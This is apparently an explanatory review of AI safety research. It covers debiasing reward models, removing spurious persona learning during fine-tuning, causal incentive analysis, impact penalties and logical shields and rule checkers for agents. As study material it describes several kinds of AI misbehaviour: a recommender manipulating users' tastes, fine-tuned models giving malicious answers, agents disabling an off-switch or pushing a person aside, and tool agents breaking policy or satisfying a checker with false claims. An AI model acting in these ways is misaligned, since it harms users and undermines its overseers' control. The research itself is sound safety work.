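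The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. RRM, an earlier method, also moves answers between questions but does not rewrite them.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
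| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

These models compare two answers directly. With models that score each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to two points, and it scored lower than RRM on hard chat (65.8% against 69.2%). On a second benchmark, which rewords the inputs without changing their meaning, Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording.

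Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning, where Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good could help even without a causal graph. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker rewriter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and still reached 85.2%. They take this as a sign that the causal method matters more than the rewriter's knowledge, but Gemma 3 was three times the size of the reward model. A better argument for the method is that rewrites alone, without ties, did worse than every version with ties.

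Srivastava and colleagues concede that the rewrites only approximate true counterfactuals. In the capital example, a language model asked to make answer A wrong might write "No, I think it may be Melbourne", and the pair would then also train the reward model to score hedging lower. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, and note that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content.

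Crome doesn't need a list of irrelevant attributes because it has a language model list the relevant ones. If that model lists a warm tone as part of quality, Crome will reward warmth. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) claims that the relevant factors can be identified from the data even if nobody has measured the irrelevant ones. Like the identifiability results for images, this depends on assumptions about how the data are generated.

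### Simple corrections, and where the pressure goes

The obvious alternative to causal methods is to adjust the reward model's score for length. A length penalty deducts a fixed amount per word, while calibration fits a curve of score against length and subtracts the fitted value. Few studies compare these adjustments directly with causal methods, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) omits CRM because its code was not public. Wang and colleagues found that CRM gave a better trade-off between length and quality than a length penalty, though they report this only as plots of many runs.

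Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and removed the direction that separates the two averages. This uses pairs that differ mainly in length, as a causal method would. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen answers improved for four of the five models on a measure that adjusts for length. The same approach failed for flattery because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

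Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and a length penalty, using four random seeds per setting. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, both figures stayed at their starting levels. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the damage.

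Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because optimization produces new answers, and the corrected reward may behave differently on them. They therefore recommend training a language model on the corrected reward, or at least running best-of-N sampling, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

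By this standard, none of the 30 published corrections they survey has been shown to remove a bias cleanly. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting, including the correction by Fein and colleagues, which did so for one of its five reward models. CRM and Crome are among twelve that improved the final answers but were not checked on enough other attributes. The trivia experiment used a plain length penalty, so it does not show that either causal method shifts bias in this way, but nobody has ruled that out.

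Length is also partly relevant to quality, because a fuller explanation is sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in a set of web questions. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. A second team measured a drop of only 3.2 points for the same procedure, but preferred to let the weight on length depend on the prompt, so that long answers can still score well when the prompt asks for detail. A graph that marks length as irrelevant cannot represent such a rule. After training, a language model judge preferred the second team's method in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%, and the rest were ties.

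### Finding the correlation during fine-tuning

A language model can also learn spurious correlations when a developer fine-tunes it directly on examples, without a reward model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training examples gave an educational reason for the same code.

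Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this with a causal graph in which the curator's intent is a common cause of the task (insecure code) and of a persona (someone hiding malice). Every training example contains both, so the model learns both. Their method, GRASP, published in May 2026, tries to separate them without any labels:

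1. Fine-tune the model as usual, and record how each weight matrix changed.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, written uvᵀ, where u and v are the top singular vectors of the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time subtracting from every gradient g its component along that pattern: g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The original model keeps whatever it already knew about the persona, but fine-tuning can no longer strengthen it along that pattern. The method assumes that the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task spreads its effect over many directions. If the persona's push has strength S, and the task's has strength M spread evenly over k directions, the overlap between the pattern found and the true persona is at least about

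1 − 2M/(S√k),

given enough examples, where 1 is a perfect match. With a persona ten times as strong as the task and k = 25, this is 0.96. If the two are equally strong and k = 4, it is 0, which guarantees nothing.

The first of the three tests in the table used a 32-billion-parameter model, and the other two used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Incoherent answers do not count as malicious here.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
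|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: malicious answers elsewhere | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: success at the task | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice: malicious answers elsewhere | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice: right-leaning answers on politics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| Financial advice: quality of content (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The code result is impressive because some malicious answers returned with longer training in a version that used labelled examples to find the persona. The financial test is the only one that uses text by ordinary people, in this case Reddit posts written disproportionately by right-leaning authors. GRASP removed more than half of the political drift in that test. But fine-tuning made the financial advice worse with or without GRASP, so the original model was better on both financial advice and political drift.

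Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. The guarantee does not hold when a trait is a natural part of the task, which they consider a strength because the method then has nothing spurious to identify. But the procedure as written removes the strongest pattern whether or not the guarantee holds. If a company fine-tuned a model on polite replies to customers, that pattern might be the politeness. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, so a person still has to judge which attributes are irrelevant, though only after the method has found a candidate.

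## Causal diagrams and impact penalties against side effects

Even an accurate reward can give an agent a reason to do harm. A recommender system rewarded for every click may count clicks perfectly and still score higher by changing what its users like than by showing them what they already like. Removing spurious correlations from the reward would not help, because the link between people's tastes and their clicks is real. Some researchers therefore try to remove the agent's reason to change certain things, while others penalize it for any large change.

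### Reading incentives off a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such problems with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs where some variables are decisions the agent makes and others are utilities it tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before it decides, and all other arrows show cause and effect. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on its observations. Once the agent has a policy and every other variable has an equation, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so one can calculate interventions and counterfactuals in it.

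Suppose a recommender shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on a gardening post with probability 0.5 and on a political post with probability 0.4. Seeing a political post today raises the probability of clicking on one tomorrow to 0.8, while seeing a gardening post changes nothing. Tomorrow the recommender will show whichever kind the user then prefers. Starting with gardening gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks, and starting with politics gives 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A recommender that maximizes clicks therefore starts with the political post, even though the user initially prefers gardening.

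Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the total utility and X a variable, here the user's tastes. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had after some decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

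where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. The optimal decision in the example is politics, with 1.2 expected clicks. If the user saw the political post but kept the tastes of someone who had seen gardening, the expected number would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The difference of 0.3 clicks comes entirely from the change in taste.

A designer can look for such incentives using only the diagram, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. The user's tastes before using the system also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the decision, so the recommender has no such incentive to control them.

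A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If a political post raised tomorrow's probability to just 0.45, the recommender would gain nothing by changing the user's taste, yet the diagram would look the same. Diagrams also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Drawing one requires knowing where the arrows go, although Everitt and colleagues point out that many of them follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

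To remove the path, they suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. This model would predict 0.4 for a political post on both days, so the recommender would gain nothing by showing one today. However, if the training data came from people who had already seen many political posts, the model might predict 0.8, and the recommender would show politics on both days.

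### Scoring an agent as if the variable had been left alone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general training method. It is meant for variables they call delicate, meaning that designers cannot easily specify a good value for them and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage.

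The method scores each action as if the delicate variables had followed the course they would have taken under a baseline policy:

score(a) = E[U_{π, Z_ā, a}]

Here a is the action, π is the policy the agent will follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the set of values the delicate variables Z would have taken after the baseline action ā. All other variables respond to a as usual. Path-specific fairness uses the same kind of calculation to exclude unfair causal paths from a decision.

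If the baseline is to show gardening, the user's probability of clicking on politics stays at 0.4. Starting with politics then scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because tomorrow's best post would still be gardening. Starting with gardening scores 1.0, so the recommender now starts with gardening.

The objective removes the reason to change the user's taste but does not prevent the change. Consider a second user, who already clicks on political posts with probability 0.6. Politics scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and gardening 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the recommender shows politics, only because this user likes it. If the post again raises the probability to 0.8, the user's taste changes as it would under an ordinary objective, and the recommender's next calculation starts from the new taste.

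Farquhar and colleagues say that such side effects can remain. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. A user's political preferences would not be stable if the posts that interest the user most also happened to be radicalizing. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many directions, but know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

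In a demonstration of the method, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns the 10 points. The path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still blocking the short route, so the agent takes the long one. But if it acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the short route. The objective would give it no reason to pull the person out, because it earns nothing for moving the person into or out of the river.

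Their second test is a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three baselines: simulating what a harmless policy would have led to, assuming a simple rule for how preferences develop, and holding preferences fixed. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

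Calculating the score also requires causal knowledge that experiments usually cannot supply. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user visit more often, and frequent visits lead both to more clicks and to new tastes. The clicks must be calculated from the number of visits after action a, but the tastes from the number after the baseline action, and no single user can be observed after both. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments alone can identify these effects only one step ahead. Identifying them further ahead requires additional assumptions, which designers can build into a simulator but cannot easily check in real people.

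### Charging for lost possibilities

Path-specific objectives also require someone to name the delicate variables, which is impractical for a robot in a room full of things it could break. An impact penalty needs no such list, and it applies to accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

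(reward for the task) − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a hard limit on actions, a penalty still allows large changes when the task is worth them. If breaking something costs 5 points, a robot will not smash a vase to save a second worth 1 point, but it will break eggs for an omelette worth 50.

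A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. This has its maximum value after any irreversible action, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare everything that the agent could still bring about. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum covers all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it usually shrinks by 1% for every step required.

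For example, a room with three vases has eight possible states if we ignore the robot's position, since each vase is either intact or broken. With all three intact, every state is reachable. If we also ignore the 1% discount, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 7/8 = 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds less than the last, and the third adds only 0.125. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this, but people would have to supply the weights.

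They tested relative reachability in a small grid where a robot has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the robot can still move it. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box, so the simple reversibility measure gave both the maximum penalty and the robot took the shortest route. With relative reachability, the robot took the longer route.

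### What the baseline rewards

The baseline state s′ is a counterfactual, and the wrong one can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. The most obvious choice is the agent's starting state. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while a robot crosses the restaurant. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached. With relative reachability and this baseline, the robot took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. On a scale from 0 for this behaviour to 1 for leaving the dish alone, the robot scored 0, compared with 0.8 without a penalty.

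Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the problem with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. A robot that rescues the vase and leaves it alone for the remaining 17 steps ends with 33 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after three steps, it ends with 47. The robot in the test did put the vase back, whereas a robot without a penalty almost always left it safe.

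A third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The robot is then penalized for the rescue only once, when it happens. Afterwards the vase is safe in the baseline world too, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The table shows the results for relative reachability with the 1% discount.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
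|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Never having acted | yes | no | yes |
| Skipping the latest action | yes | yes | yes |

A comparison with this baseline has to include later effects, because a vase that the robot has just put on the belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the world would develop from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more. They describe a case that this method still handles badly, in which an agent is driving along a winding road. Doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to specify such a default for every task.

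These results are a proof of concept, because the agent had a perfect simulator for calculating the baselines and Krakovna and colleagues chose β by the score for desired behaviour. A designer could not measure that score without already knowing which side effects to look for.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is not feasible beyond small grids. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the list of states with a small set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the amount of that goal it could still achieve after taking action a in state s. Its reward becomes

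R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking things interferes with most goals, probably including the one the designers really had in mind.

For example, a robot might have three auxiliary goals with values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Smashing a vase would change them to 4, 6 and 5, a total change of 7 out of 20, or 0.35. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.23 points. Walking around the vase might change only the first value, to 9.8, for a penalty of less than 0.01. The robot will walk around the vase unless the delay loses it more than about 0.23 points.

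In this example, the increase from 4 to 5 also counts as impact. Turner and colleagues included increases because an agent that disables its off-switch can better achieve almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that this also penalizes the agent for useful changes that increase what it can do.

AUP produced the best outcome in all five gridworlds in the 2019 tests. The agent avoided trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, but it used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, and it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it made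 the same choices as AUP on both points, so the difference in results has more to do with baselines than with whether the penalty is based on goals or states.

The successful version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version without a model disabled the off-switch, because the shutdown came one step too late for its comparison to register most of the effect. Results also depended on the penalty's weight, λ. Reaching the target ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing and never finished when λ was above 1.

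### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote that both penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. They offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green patterns earn nothing, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

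*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP with a single auxiliary goal on four SafeLife tasks. A network learned to compress pictures of the game into one number, and the goal was to make this number large. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
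|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

This effect is remarkable for a meaningless goal, but the agents played the levels they had trained on. Agents with a simpler penalty, which counts the cells that differ from their starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents when the task was to remove cells, or to create them in levels with more green patterns. Green patterns do not change on their own in those tasks, so this penalty is close to the side-effect score. AUP's comparison with doing nothing helped most when new cells appeared at random, because there the agent with the simple penalty usually wandered around and earned no reward.

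In further runs of the first task, AUP caused fewer side effects than the ordinary agent regardless of how many levels the agents trained on, even when every game used a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, although more goals had reduced side effects in the earlier gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

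### Causal knowledge and larger agents

These methods all use some knowledge of causes instead of a list of forbidden outcomes, but they differ in how much of that knowledge they need and who has to supply it.

| Method | What the designer specifies | What someone must know, learn or simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive analysis | decisions and utilities | which variables affect which |
| Path-specific objectives | delicate variables and a baseline policy | how those variables would develop under the baseline, and how the reward would then respond to each action |
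| Relative reachability | what counts as doing nothing | the results of doing nothing, and which states can lead to which |
| AUP | what counts as doing nothing, and auxiliary goals | how each action affects the ability to achieve each goal |

AUP requires the least human input, because an agent can learn the values in the last row by trial and error. But the penalty works only if those values reflect the harm. If smashing a vase does not affect any auxiliary goal, or affects one only long after the comparison ends, the penalty is zero.

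Krakovna and colleagues mention the example of a software agent that removes a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. Doing nothing is easy to define here, but relative reachability would have to compare all possible contents of the disk, and AUP would need reliable estimates of what the agent could still do after each deletion. None of the experiments above shows that either method can do this. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes earlier research on side effects as generally limited to simple gridworlds, and its own experiments use SafeLife. The larger of Farquhar and colleagues' two tests of path-specific objectives is the simulated recommender.

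*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents that repair software or play text-based games. The agent is still penalized for departing from a cautious default, but scores from other models replace AUP's learned values. These scores rate an action and do not estimate what the agent could achieve afterwards, so the results do not show whether AUP itself would work for such agents.

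## Logical rules that restrict what an agent may do

Unlike an impact penalty, a shield removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, regardless of how much reward they would bring. But it covers only harms that someone has written a rule against.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, which can describe sequences of events. In their main example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns by trial and error to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is

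G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the third line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps.

The model contains only what matters for this rule. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the model does not describe this.

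A shield that looked only one second ahead would act too late. At 95 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule in the next second, but the valve then has to stay open and could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game against an environment that may do anything the model permits. In outline, an algorithm marks every state that breaks the rule, then keeps marking states in which every available action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

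For the tank, this game has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it could add 6 litres and the highest safe level is 99. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it could lower the level by 3 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could be followed by a violation that no later choice could rule out.

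The guarantee applies from the first step of training and doesn't depend on how the agent learns. A designer can place the shield before the agent, as a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even for an agent that no longer learns. However, if the shield always corrects an agent's mistakes, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

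Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. However, it read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The Seaquest test therefore did not require the shield to recognize dangerous situations from images.

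### When the sensors are uncertain

A camera gives probabilities, not certain facts. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, therefore reweight the agent's actions instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_b P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose action a in situation s, and π⁺ is the probability after shielding. A program in ProbLog, the language DeepProbLog is based on, calculates P(safe | s, a) from the rules and the outputs of neural detectors.

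Suppose a detector puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle always causes a crash. Accelerating is then safe with probability 0.2, and suppose braking is safe with probability 0.95. Without the shield, an agent that accelerates with probability 0.7 and brakes with probability 0.3 acts safely with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.425. The shield changes the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.425 ≈ 0.33 and that of braking to 0.285/0.425 ≈ 0.67, which raises the probability of acting safely to about 0.70. Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never lowers the probability of acting safely, as the program calculates it, but the agent in this example still accelerates about a third of the time.

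Training also adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent acts safely. The detectors are trained beforehand and then frozen, so the agent cannot reduce this penalty through a reasoning shortcut.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm and with a hard shield, which rounds every detector output to yes or no. With rounding, a direction with a 40% chance of fire counts as perfectly safe. The agents had to collect stars while avoiding fixed fires (Stars) or moving ones (Pacman), or drive a car around a track without touching the grass. The table averages two versions of each game, with detectors more than 99% accurate. The researchers scaled both measures separately for each version, so most values lie between 0 and 1.

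| Game | Measure | No shield | Hard shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | violations | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| | reward | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Pacman | violations | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| | reward | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | violations | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| | reward | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations in every game without losing reward, but in Pacman it prevented less than a third of violations. Yang and colleagues tuned the weight of its penalty for each version of a game based on the number of violations, while the hard shield had no such setting. This tuning probably matters little, because other moderate weights gave similar results. But with the heaviest weight they tried, the probabilistic shield averaged 0.60 violations, slightly more than the hard shield's 0.55.

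The hard shield made the car less safe than no shield, and violations rose to 0.76 even with perfect detectors. Yang and colleagues explain that the detectors register nearby grass but not the car's speed, so the shield cannot predict when the car will slide off the track. The rule also has gaps. As printed, it never uses the detector for grass straight ahead, and it does not apply when there is grass on both sides.

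Shields that look further ahead can reduce violations, but they soon become slow to evaluate. In Pacman, a shield that looked one step ahead needed 4 detectors and took 0.01 seconds to evaluate, with violations of 0.82. Looking three steps ahead required 24 detectors and 0.66 seconds, and violations fell to 0.57. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, and Yang and colleagues report no trained agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that describing several future steps exactly in such a program can be cumbersome.

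### Rules for agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that cancels a flight booking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that such a tool may carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that company policy forbids. For example, the agent may cancel a non-refundable booking without triggering an error. The policy is only text that the agent is told to follow, so some developers now put a rule checker between the agent and its tools.

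*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that consist of an event, a condition and a response. One rule runs before every bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Rules can also stop the agent, replace its action or have a language model reconsider the action.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that rules can stop known hazards but not that a user would anticipate every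 hazard.

For an agent that writes code, the reported success rate is above 90%. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. That is 79%, or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent had not written the risky code. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. Roughly one warning in six was therefore unnecessary, and a user who gets many such warnings may start to approve them without looking.

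Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, automate more of the work. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, the system uses further models and tools to decide which conditions hold. Each rule r has a weight θᵣ, and a possible situation gets a probability proportional to

exp(Σ θᵣ), summed over the rules that it satisfies.

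The guard compares the probabilities of two situations, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does not. Suppose the only relevant rule is that deleting data requires confirmation, its weight is 2, and nobody has confirmed. Deleting breaks the rule, so the probabilities of deleting and not deleting are in the ratio 1 to e², or about 0.12 and 0.88, and the guard blocks the action. With a weight of 0.1, they would be about 0.48 and 0.52, and a guard with a small tolerance would allow the deletion. Chen and colleagues use soft weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and strictly enforcing them all could block many legitimate actions.

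On their own benchmark of web tasks, which includes agents under attack, the guard identified 90.1% of the violated rules and raised a false alarm on 4.8% of safe runs. GPT-4o, when asked about each rule in turn, found 72% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 17% of safe runs. Even a 4.8% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance where violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs broke a rule, the guard would stop about 48 legitimate runs along with at most 10 bad ones.

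Chen and colleagues also let the guard advise an agent working on six websites. The average share of completed tasks without a policy violation rose from 45% to 64%. On the software platform GitLab it rose from 23% to 51%, so the agent still broke a rule in about half of the tasks it completed there. The comparison does not include how many tasks the agent completed with and without the guard, so it does not show whether the guard caused the agent to complete fewer tasks.

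False alarm rates vary widely between systems. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a guard without logical rules, Llama Guard 3, which is a network trained to recognize unsafe content. It caught 85% of violations in a curated set while blocking 9% of legitimate cases, but it caught only 54% of attacks in which outsiders had planted instructions for the agent. The two results come from different tests, so they do not show which kind of guard is better.

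### Checking the call, and translating the policy

Newer systems try to remove the language model's judgement from the final check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant, to check each tool call before it runs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. This result follows from the design, since the same policy blocks calls and defines violations. The more informative result is that the agents' success at the tasks did not change significantly when the guard also gave them feedback.

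A checker also needs reliable facts. If a refund requires a verified customer and the checker relies on the agent to report that the customer is verified, the agent can satisfy the rule with a false claim. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a checker that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, and needs no language model while the agent runs. This excludes claims the agent made up, but not false statements from the user.

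*Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan before any of it runs. An automated verifier must show that every tool call meets its requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path the plan could take complies with the policy. This can catch calls that look harmless individually but together break the policy. But the verifier can only account for outcomes included in each tool's description.

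All these checks depend on correct rules, which someone has to write. *NOMOS* notes that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who maintains the policy. Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules for their three kinds of agent. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed 29% of the hazards. But elsewhere they give 95.56% as the share of hazards that the rules stopped, so the robot figures are unclear.

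Three of the rules were wrong even though they were valid and a checker could enforce them perfectly. Given a guideline not to pour liquids when the result would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. A rule about lit candles did not check whether the robot was holding one. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that language models usually produce logic in the correct format but often get the meaning wrong. No study in the survey reduced errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. Asking the user to settle ambiguities and breaking a policy into smaller parts both reduce these errors, but neither eliminates them.

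Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a company's policy document into logic, then use a solver to test a language model's answers against it. A mistake in translating either the document or the answer can make the solver's result wrong about the original policy.

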